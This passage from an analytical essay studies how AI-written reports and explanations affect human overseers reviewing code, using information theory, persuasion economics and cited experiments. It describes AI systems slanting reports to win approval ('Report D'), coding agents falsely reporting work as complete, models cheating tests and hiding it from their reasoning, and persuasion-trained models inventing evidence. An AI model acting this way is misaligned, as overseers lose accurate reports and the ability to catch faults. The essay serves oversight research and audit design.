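Code review seems especially prone to high overlap, since much of what a reviewer knows about a change may come from the AI that wrote it. If the AI misunderstood the task, its code, tests and summary may all contain the same misunderstanding, in which case their agreement gives the reviewer no more assurance than any one of them alone.

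### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers who study actual overseers usually distinguish *over-reliance*, which is following the AI when it is wrong, from *under-reliance*, which is failing to follow it when it is right. A single accuracy figure can hide both, because an explanation that makes people agree with everything the AI says will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

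*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) defines under-reliance as how often people are wrong when the AI is right, and over-reliance as how much worse people do with the AI than without it when the AI is wrong. The comparison with unaided people matters because someone who errs on a hard case may have erred without the AI too.

But both rates depend on hindsight, so a calibrated overseer can score badly. The best response to Report B is to reject everything, which counts as heavy under-reliance because it means rejecting 720 sound changes that the AI cleared. An overseer who follows every verdict shows no under-reliance but loses almost twice as much. The rates help diagnose what went wrong, but they can't replace the expected loss.

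### Programmers checking an AI's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the worked case. The researchers asked 36 people each to complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that the automatic checks caught, and in two it contained a defect that the checks missed. They had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

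Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often it was the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would.

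Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking failed. In 40 tasks, participants tested something specific to the requirements, and in 35 of those the result could have exposed the defect. In five of the 35, participants had the decisive evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. They got no value from that evidence, though a calibrated overseer would have got its full value.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation helps people judge AI-written code. In the study, 86 programmers each judged ten AI-written assertions, most with a comment in plain English. An assertion is a line of code that specifies a condition a function's result must satisfy, and reviewing one should be easier than reviewing the whole function. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only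 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

Comments brought no overall improvement, even when they described the assertion exactly. Comments that left out one of its conditions seemed to do harm. Programmers who read them were right 54% of the time, against 63% with no comment, and felt more confident (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale of 0 to 5). The rise in confidence was statistically reliable, but the fall in accuracy was reliable only in comparison with exact comments. For an ideal reader who can see the assertion, a comment on it has no value but can do no harm.

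In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants accepted or rejected nine real code changes with an AI's recommendation. They agreed with the AI 67% of the time when it gave no reasons, 89% when it gave review comments, and 77% when it gave both comments and notes on particular lines. The higher agreement with explanations looks like a benefit. Participants said they trusted the AI most when it gave the fullest explanation, but they agreed with it most often when it gave only review comments, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what people do.

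However, the AI's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision. The experiment could therefore detect under-reliance, which fell from 33% to 11% when the AI added comments, but not over-reliance. A comment that made everyone agree with the AI would have scored 100%, even if it gave them no good reason to agree. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest including flawed recommendations next time.

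### Explanations, evidence and debate

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding an explanation brought no significant improvement. More recent experiments suggest that the effect depends on the kind of explanation and on the reader.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates answers to questions from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Few participants could solve the questions, so they had to rely on whatever came with the answer. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and each version had 25 people. The last column of the table applies their acceptance rates to the worked case:

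| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Loss per change in the worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 1.40 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 1.37 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 1.29 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 1.28 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.20 |

The one-sided argument mostly made people more likely to agree, and its behavioural value in the worked case would be only 0.03, compared with 0.20 for the two-sided version. But every loss in the column is higher than the loss of 0.8 from rejecting everything unread. The participants are not entirely to blame for these losses, since they earned 25 cents for each correct judgement and had no reason to be especially wary of wrong answers.

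In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't really support their conclusion that reasoning traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The advantage of the two-sided version is also uncertain, because each percentage comes from about a hundred judgements, and a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

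*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) gives a clearer example of explanations persuading people without helping them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Text explanations led 76.7% of people with no experience of AI to trust its suggestion when it was right, and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience were less easily misled across all types of explanation, but also slightly less willing to switch when the AI was right.

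Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and varied how much those people saw of a second AI's work on the same task. The second AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a typical person. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, so the researchers concentrated on those. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output.

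Only the group shown the search results and quotations alone did significantly better than unaided people. Its accuracy was 79% when the AI's own verdict was right, against 71% without help, and 64% when the verdict was wrong, against 62%. Groups that also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

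The two kinds of measure conflict directly here. The AI's full output included the quotations, so the quotations alone are a garbling of it, and by Blackwell's theorem an ideal reader could never do better with only the quotations. Real people benefited from the quotations alone but got no reliable benefit from the full output. A designer who relied on decision value would have shown them the full output.

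Another way to present both sides is *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be the false one, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

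The first group gained more partly because it started below chance and had more errors to correct. The final scores are nine points apart, with fewer than a hundred people in each group, so debate's advantage is less certain than the headline result suggests. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, one-round debate neither helped nor hurt.

An overseer can also be an AI, and weaker models were less dependable judges. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. The same debates therefore had positive value for one model and negative value for the other, which Bongard's measure allows and decision value does not.

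An assistant can help an overseer when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant for reviewing court cases in which the defendant never responded. In an experiment with a sample of 204, people who used the assistant checked the legal requirements faster and more accurately than unaided people. They also improved on unaided people's results by more than the assistant did alone.

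### What training could gain, and what happens now

The best reason to consider an ideal overseer, even after so many failures by real readers, is that a manager can't tell from behavioural value what to fix. An overseer who ignores Report A and one who ignores Report B both get a behavioural value of 0, but the reports' decision values are 0.52 and 0, so the first overseer needs training and the second is right to ignore the report. An overseer who uses Report A perfectly will still approve 20 faulty changes in a thousand. Guo and colleagues object to scoring people against the outcome instead of the best decision available at the time. Scoring against the outcome would blame this overseer for the AI's mistakes.

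With Report B, the gap between the ideal and the actual result is 0.68 per change. An overseer who learned the report's true error rates would go back to rejecting everything and save that amount. Telling the overseer those rates would therefore be worth more than Report A, which saves 0.52.

The reply assumes that training can close the gap, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the next three. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, because they chose better tests and interpreted the results better. Some of this improvement could be due to ordinary practice, and their confidence hardly changed. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experienced programmers judged assertions more accurately. Jain and colleagues warned participants in several places that the AI's output might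 mislead them, but the participants still over-relied on it.

Behavioural values go out of date. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people after more practice, unaided accuracy had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer helped, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than they were alone. A company that had chosen its report format from the first test alone would have been using the wrong one.

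The choice between the two therefore depends on what the company can change. If it is choosing which report to give today's reviewers, it should use behavioural value, even where an ideal reader would rank the reports the other way. If it can retrain the reviewers or pass the decision to a program that follows Bayes' rule, decision value shows how much there is to gain.

Even a recent behavioural test may overstate how well overseers catch faults. In the coding experiment, half of the solutions that initially passed the automatic checks were faulty, far more than most reviewers would meet at work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second group contained only six people, so this is a hint at most. If the pattern holds, an overseer whose AI is nearly always right will be least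 alert when a fault does occur.

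## Can the measures cope with a report written to persuade?

All the measures so far take a report's error rates as fixed. That suits a noisy wire, a weather forecast or a sample from a batch of goods, because their errors don't depend on what the reader does next. But an AI's reports change with training. If developers reward an AI whenever people approve its work, training will favour whatever reports get the work approved, whether or not they are accurate.

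Economists study this problem as *strategic communication* between a sender, who has information and wants something, and a receiver, who makes the decision. In the code case, the AI is the sender and the overseer is the receiver.

### Messages that the overseer can't check

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a sender who knows the state and can say anything, at no cost, to a receiver who can't check it. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the true value. The closer their interests, the more the sender can convey. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later repaired part of the proof, but the theorem stands.)

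Suppose a change needs between 0 and 60 minutes of review, with every length equally likely, and the AI always wants the overseer to spend 6 minutes less than the change needs. If the overseer believed exact figures, the AI would do best to understate each by 6 minutes. Once the overseer learned to add the 6 minutes back, the AI would do best to understate by 12.

An exact scale can't stay credible here, but a scale of two words can. Suppose "easy" means that a change needs less than 42 minutes and "hard" means that it needs 42 or more. The overseer then spends the average time for each word, which is 21 minutes for "easy" and 51 for "hard". When a change needs exactly 42 minutes, the AI would like the overseer to spend 36. That is equally far from 21 and 51, so the AI gains nothing by switching words. If each side's loss grows with the square of the error, a gap of 2 minutes between their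 wishes would allow up to four words, while a gap of 15 minutes or more would make every message uninformative.

An overseer who can only approve or reject is in a worse position. If the AI's goal is to get every change approved, sound or faulty, it will always use whichever words lead to approval. Its report then carries 0 bits and has a decision value of 0, however much information the AI has. By this theory, the overseer should ignore the report unless something makes its wording depend on the facts.

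### Report D

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) considers a sender who can't lie but can choose what to reveal. Their example is a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation but decides which witnesses to question and which tests to run. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

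The same method gives the best report for an AI that wants approval and knows which changes are faulty. The overseer approves only if the chance of a fault is at most 1/11. The AI should clear every sound change, since flagging one would lose an approval and also make the clears less credible. It should then clear as many faulty changes as the overseer's threshold allows. If it clears a share *x* of them, the chance of a fault after a clear is

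0.2*x* / (0.8 + 0.2*x*) = 1/11, which gives *x* = 0.4

This is Report D. For a thousand changes:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, so the overseer rejects | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Clear, so the overseer approves | 80 | 800 | 880 |

Approval rises from 0 to 88%, although only 80% of the changes are sound. No report could get a calibrated overseer to approve more. The overseer's probabilities that a change is sound must average 0.8, and the overseer approves a change only if that probability is at least 10/11, so the approval rate can't exceed 0.8 ÷ (10/11), or 0.88.

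The 80 missed faults lose 800, exactly what the overseer would lose by rejecting everything unread, so the decision value is 0. Report D is in fact the report with no false alarms that catches 60% of faults, which appeared earlier as the most informative useless report. If the overseer gained anything by approving the cleared changes, the AI could slip in a few more faults and still get its approvals. (At exactly 1/11 the overseer could just as well reject. An AI that wanted to be safe would clear 39% of faults instead of 40%, leaving the overseer a gain of 0.02.)

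A stricter overseer gets a more informative report, but no more value from it:

| Loss from a missed fault | Faulty changes cleared | Approval rate | Bits | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 96% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 88% | 0.335 | 0 |
| 20 | 20% | 84% | 0.49 | 0 |
| 100 | 4% | 81% | 0.66 | 0 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender fixes the error rates in advance and that the receiver knows them. This is a strong assumption for a salesman, but it may fit an AI better, because a model's weights stay the same between updates and a developer can measure its error rates over thousands of cases. A sender who can't commit to error rates does no better, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as a sender in any other communication game. The 88% limit therefore holds for any AI that faces a calibrated overseer.

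It doesn't hold for an overseer who has learned to trust Report A and doesn't notice when the AI starts reporting differently. If the AI cleared every change, this overseer would approve them all and lose 2 per change instead of 0.8.

### How the measures score Report D

| | Report A | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 74% | 48% | 88% |
| Mutual information | 0.358 bits | 0.222 bits | 0.335 bits |
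| Kharkevich's measure, goal of a right decision | 2.17 bits | 1.77 bits | 2.20 bits |
| Decision value | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 |

Kharkevich's measure ranks Report D first because Report D leads to 80 wrong decisions in a thousand and Report A to 100. The measure doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, though all 80 are missed faults and most of the 100 are needless rejections. A developer who rewarded the AI on this measure would push it from Report A towards Report D. Even an AI that cleared everything would score 2 bits if its reports were read by the overseer who trusts Report A, because 80% of the approvals would be right.

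Mutual information ranks Report D slightly below Report A but well above Report C, which saves the overseer 0.48 per change. For a calibrated overseer, Bongard's measure gives the same figures. Stratonovich's ceiling for 0.335 bits is about 0.6, which is correct as a ceiling but gives the overseer no information about Report D.

An AI that knew every fault and was rewarded only for bits would do best to reveal everything. But if it were rewarded mainly for approval, a small added reward for bits would not make full disclosure its best choice. Suppose each approval earns 1 point and each bit earns a bonus. Full disclosure gets 80% approval and 0.722 bits, while Report D gets 88% approval and 0.335 bits, so Report D earns more points unless the bonus is above about 0.21 points per bit.

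### Whether reports match the work

Report D is a theoretical extreme, but coding agents' reports have a similar slant. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. The paper also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69% of them overstated the success of the work. In one case the agent reported "Done" after it had merged a change, passed 225 tests and pushed the result to the wrong branch.

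*AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, similarly compared final reports with the records. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In Report D, too, only the good news is ever false. But the numbers are small, and honest mistakes about whether code works would produce the same pattern as a slant towards approval.

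Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 23% of them. These episodes became less common over time, but the share that involved misreporting grew. The method misses every false report that the developer believed.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

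Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer might hope that this reasoning is harder to slant than a closing summary. Researchers usually test this by slipping a hint into a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the reasoning should mention the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test 41,832 times on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Their reasoning acknowledged an influential hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier experiments had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both models from early 2025. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers that followed did.

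Suppose the fault in the worked case is reliance on a hint, and that models never admit it falsely. An admission rate below 60% then has no decision value, because the overseer would still reject everything. Of the 12 models, the one with the lowest admission rate would be worth nothing to the overseer, and the one with the highest would be worth 0.60. Reading only the answers would be worth nothing, and reading the reasoning would be worth 0.55. These figures are rough, since Young reports that the choice of classifier can move the measured rates by as much as 13 percentage points.

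Hints in multiple-choice questions may also show written reasoning at its worst, because a model given an answer hardly needs to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a model depends on its reasoning by putting errors into it and checking whether they affect what follows, and relates this dependence to the difficulty of the task. But Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that training on problems with checkable answers made reasoning more transparent only with some kinds of training data, and that better performance did not imply more transparency.

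Developers can also train for openness, and one method uses a reward in bits. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a model for the mutual information between its reasoning *Z* and its output *O*, given the prompt *X*. If *Y* is the property that an overseer cares about, such as whether the code cheats on its tests, this splits into two parts:

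I(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + I(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*)

Only the first part helps the overseer. Reasoning that listed every variable name would raise the second part and leave the first at zero. Anwar and colleagues therefore call this information necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. This information is also about what the AI is about to write, whereas the overseer's unknown state is whether the code works.

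Even so, the reward has helped. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a small model that had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating and to leave this out of its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheats. After training with the bit reward and a limit on how much the model's outputs could change, the monitor caught 37.4% and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other solutions. With those error rates, the overseer in the worked case would still reject everything.

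### Training for approval

The usual way to train a model on people's judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each of a model's programs and could run their own tests. The training reward imitated how such students check code, by counting a program as right if it passed the two simplest tests. The students' approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs the model wrote after training, though these were hardly any more often correct. The students' share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Experiments with questions about long passages gave similar results.

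In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the set-up may explain much of this. In the passage experiments, the model that gave the rewards was not given the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good. When they repaired one of these experiments, training made the answers more accurate instead. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat the tests with human judges. The passage results now look unreliable as evidence about ordinary RLHF, and the programming result still stands but with less support.

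*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with the original paper. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements).

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An overseer who judged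 these conversations by their amount of semantic content, as in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, would have given the highest ratings to those densest in factual claims. But political questions have no known right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models led anyone to a worse decision.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to play the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. A second AI played the juror and stated its probability of convicting. The reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability. With conviction as the goal, Kharkevich's measure compares the same probabilities, before and after the prosecutor's argument. The models were therefore trained on something close to Kharkevich's measure, but for the prosecutor's goal rather than the juror's.

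One model moved a sceptical juror from an initial probability of 0.1 to an average of 0.59 before training and 0.96 after it. By Kharkevich's formula, those shifts equal about 2.6 and 3.3 bits. Invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. When Wei and colleagues asked the models about these inventions, the models often accepted them as true, so not all of the fabrication was deliberate. Honest methods such as logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods. Since the juror was an AI, the experiment is better evidence about what such a reward teaches a sender than about how easily that sender would fool a person.

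### Audits, penalties and cases with known answers

Even a weak audit can be valuable against Report D. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a small amount of extra evidence would help their judge, because the prosecutor leaves the judge exactly undecided. Suppose the overseer has a test that catches half of all faults, whether or not the AI has cleared them, and raises no false alarms. The test alone is worth nothing in the worked case, because changes that pass it still have a 1 in 9 chance of being faulty. Report D alone is also worth nothing. Together they save 0.40 per change, because the test catches 40 of the 80 faults that Report D lets through.

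The gain lasts only while the AI's reports stay the same. If further training rewarded approvals that came after the test, the best report for the AI would clear 80% of faults, the test would remove half of these, and the overseer's loss would return to 0.8. An audit meant to measure the reports should therefore stay out of the training reward, unless the reward also penalises the faults the audit finds.

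Auditing the reports themselves is becoming practical. Yang and colleagues built an automated checker that compares each claim in a report with the agent's record of actions. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same underlying model caught only 60% when it was given a general request to look for unfaithful claims. Such a checker would remove false claims about the work but not all the missed faults, because a report can agree with every record and still describe faulty code.

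Penalties can do more if they depend on outcomes. Suppose the AI earns 1 point for an approval, an audit finds each approved fault with probability *a*, and the AI loses *F* points for each fault found. If the chance of a fault is *p*, the AI can expect 1 − *paF* points from an approval. Approving instead of rejecting changes the overseer's expected result by (1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 1 − 11*p*. If *aF* = 11, the two expressions are equal, and the AI gains from an approval exactly when the overseer does. When audits find one approved fault in twenty, the penalty has to be 220 points. A much larger penalty would make the AI flag changes that the overseer would rather approve. So the designer still needs the loss table, this time to set the reward.

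Wei and colleagues tried penalising the content of the messages. They got the best balance of persuasiveness and honesty by combining penalties for misaligned strategies with guidance on acceptable ones. Training the models to recognise fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

A developer can also make some statements hard to fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that one line of theory assumes senders can withhold information but not lie. Silence then counts against the sender. If the AI could attach a certain test record to every sound change and to no faulty one, an overseer who knew this could reject any change without that record. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies a sender with two channels, who loses nothing by misreporting in one but does lose by it in the other. A coding agent's output is somewhat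 similar, with a free-form summary beside a log that the computer writes. Even a genuine log may not support the claim next to it, as with the 225 tests that passed before the push to the wrong branch.

The overseer can also commit to a stricter rule than the losses justify. If the overseer approved only when the risk was at most 1 in 37, the rate among Report A's clears, an AI that knew every fault and wanted approval could clear only 11% of the faulty changes. The overseer would save 0.58 per change instead of nothing. A rule that demanded certainty would force such an AI to reveal everything, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out in a footnote, but it would also make Report A useless, because its clears are never certain. The overseer also has to keep to the rule when the original losses favor breaking it, as they do for a clear with a 5% risk. If overseers regularly approve such changes,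 the AI will learn in training that they do.

All these remedies require cases where somebody knows the truth independently of the report. Report D's flags are always right, so an overseer who investigated only flagged changes would find a perfect record, even though one in eleven of the changes it clears is faulty. Developers can look for these errors by checking a random sample of cleared changes, or by mixing in changes they already know are faulty. The AI must not be able to tell these test cases from ordinary work, or the measured error rates won't apply to the rest. Developers also can't count a change as sound just because somebody approved it, since Report D would then appear to have made no mistakes.

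## What it takes to estimate each measure from data

The worked case simply assumed the error rates of Reports A to D. With a real AI, someone has to measure them, and each measure of value requires different data:

| Measure | What someone has to observe | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Kharkevich's measure | Success rates with and without the report | The goal |
| Mutual information | How often each report occurs in each state | The list of states |
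| Bongard's useful information | The overseer's probabilities before and after reading, and the true state | The problem |
| Stratonovich's value curve | The prior, plus the report's mutual information | The loss table |
| Decision value | How often each report occurs in each state | The loss table |
| Complementary value | The same, plus the overseer's unaided verdicts | The loss table |
| Behavioural value | Decisions by overseers who get the report or not at random, and the true state | The loss table |

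Kharkevich's measure seems to need the simplest data, only counts of successes, but its logarithm magnifies errors in small success rates. With 100 code changes in each group, Report A's value of 2.17 bits would have a margin of error of nearly ±0.6 bits, almost all of it from the low starting rate of 20%. If unaided overseers had a true success rate of 1%, a group of 100 attempts would have a 37% chance of containing no successes, and the report's estimated value would then be infinite.

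To estimate Bongard's measure, someone has to ask overseers for probabilities, which reviewers seldom write down. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 people judged how likely an image was to belong to one of two classes. The researchers knew the right answer each time. Participants first received the answer after every judgement, then saw an AI's predictions, and finally worked without feedback for a performance bonus. In an experiment on reports, overseers could give one probability before reading and one after.

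A single wrong answer given with 100% confidence would make the average infinitely bad, so the researcher has to cap the answers. With a cap at 99%, each such mistake leaves 6.6 bits of uncertainty, and with a cap at 99.9% it leaves 10. If one answer in twenty is a mistake of this kind, moving the cap from 99% to 99.9% shifts the average by 0.17 bits, nearly half of Report A's value.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also collected confidence ratings, but corrected them using how often people at each level of confidence had been right. This correction makes sense for deciding when to use a person's answer instead of an AI's, which was their purpose, but it would be a mistake for Bongard's measure because it removes most of the penalty for overconfidence.

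The value curve requires no data on reports, but finding the ceiling for a particular report requires an estimate of its mutual information. Small samples tend to make that estimate too high. Belavkin estimated the information in past cryptocurrency prices separately for 100 training days and 25 test days, with up to 100 past price changes as predictors. With so many predictors and so few days, chance patterns can easily inflate the estimates.

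### Reports in free text

Flags and clears are easy to count in each state, but a written report is nearly always unique. If someone collects 200 reports with their outcomes and applies the formula directly, each text appears only once, with either a faulty change or a sound one. The estimated probability of that state given the text is therefore 1. This makes the estimated value of the reports about 0.8, the value of perfect information, even if the AI wrote them at random.

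One remedy is to sort the texts into categories. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) did this with prompts that programming students wrote to an AI. Two annotators worked out the categories from 60 prompts, then coded another 144 independently. Their agreement was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

If the coder doesn't know which changes were faulty, the categories can't be worth more to an ideal reader than the texts, because sorting discards detail. A coder who does know may read doubt into a vague sentence about a faulty change, and the categories then contain information that the report lacked.

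An AI can code texts faster, but it may not be independent of what it is coding. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied how AI reviewers handle software patches that look right but are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the models tested, and it also helped code the reviews and settled disagreements with the other coder, Claude Sonnet 5.5. No person checked those codes.

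Too many categories bring back the original problem. Suppose the 200 reports reveal nothing about the code, and someone sorts them into 50 categories of four. By chance, about 41% of the categories will contain only sound changes. On these 200 changes, a rule that approves only those categories appears to lose 0.41 less per change than rejecting everything. On new changes, the rule approves 41% of them at the usual one-in-five risk of a fault, and loses 0.49 more per change than rejecting everything.

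Researchers therefore fit the rule to one part of the data and score it on the rest, the *held-out* part. In *cross-validation*, they split the data into, say, five parts and hold out each in turn, fitting the rule to the other four. A negative held-out score means that the rule is bad, not that the report is harmful, because an ideal reader would ignore an uninformative report. A rule fitted to few cases will also miss some of the information in the texts, so held-out scores tend to understate decision value.

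In their paper on evaluating explanations, Guo and colleagues use held-out cases to choose the number of categories. Their program tries many ways of clustering similar texts, discards any that score more than 0.01 better on the training cases than on the held-out ones, and keeps the best of the rest. Because the program picks the best of many tries, the winning score may still be partly due to luck, and a third set of cases would give a fairer figure. Guo and colleagues also warn that people in a later experiment should see the same simplified information. Otherwise they may know more than the ideal reader whose score sets the ceiling, and could score above it.

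The other remedy is to use a model instead of an ideal reader to predict the state from the text, as Guo and colleagues do when they estimate complementary value. They note that the model needs cross-validation and a calibration check. If it predicted a 5% chance of a fault when the true chance was 15%, the supposedly ideal overseer would approve changes they should reject. The paper also compares results from three kinds of model, ranging from linear regression to neural networks.

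### How many cases a comparison needs

Estimating behavioural value doesn't require coding texts, because the measure depends only on decisions and their losses. But it does require choosing at random which overseers get the report. Ordinary review records are a poor substitute for this randomization because, as *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* acknowledges, clearly structured descriptions may accompany simpler changes or better code.

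Testing the same people before and after they see the report also gives weak evidence. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos alone and then again with an AI's comments. The scores became more accurate, but no group scored the videos twice without the AI, so practice may explain some of the gain. Using separate groups, as Jain and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

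To see how large such groups must be, suppose that one group of overseers gets Report A, the other gets nothing, and both act for the best. Without the report, the loss is 1 on 80% of changes and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16. With Report A, the loss is 10 on 2% of changes, 1 on 8% and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.28. The variance is

0.02 × 10² + 0.08 × 1² − 0.28² = 2.00

With *n* cases in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

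1.96 × √[(0.16 + 2.00)/*n*]

For a margin of 0.2 around the true value of 0.52, *n* has to be about 210. The missed faults are 2% of the cases but cause most of the variance.

Now suppose that a missed fault loses 100 and the overseers still follow the report. The report's behavioural value falls to −1.28, the variance with the report rises to about 196, and the same margin of error requires about 18,800 cases in each group. Showing only that the value is negative requires fewer cases. With about 460 in each group, the margin of error is 1.28, which equals the size of the loss, but an experiment of that size would still fail to detect the harm about half the time.

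Small experiments can also make a dangerous report look good. With 50 cases in each group, there is a 36% chance that the group with the report misses no faults. The experimenters would then estimate a value of around +0.7, with a deceptively small margin of error.

When failures are rare and cause large losses, researchers do better to measure how often overseers miss a fault, then multiply that rate by the frequency of faults and the loss. If they know how common faults are, they can test overseers mostly on faulty changes. For a loss of 100, the group with the report then needs about 3,700 cases instead of 18,800. Nearly all of the 3,700 have to be faulty, and the larger random sample would contain about as many faults, so the saving comes from reviewing fewer sound changes.

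The number of clean results needed also grows with the loss from a missed fault. Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of cleared changes and finds no faults. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below the overseer's break-even point, the sample must contain 32 changes if a missed fault loses 10, about 300 if it loses 100, and about 3,000 if it loses 1,000.

Failures in the reports themselves can be just as rare. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 1.7% of AI agents' pull requests have descriptions seriously inconsistent with the code. An experimenter sampling at random would need almost 5,900 reports to see how overseers handle 100 such descriptions.

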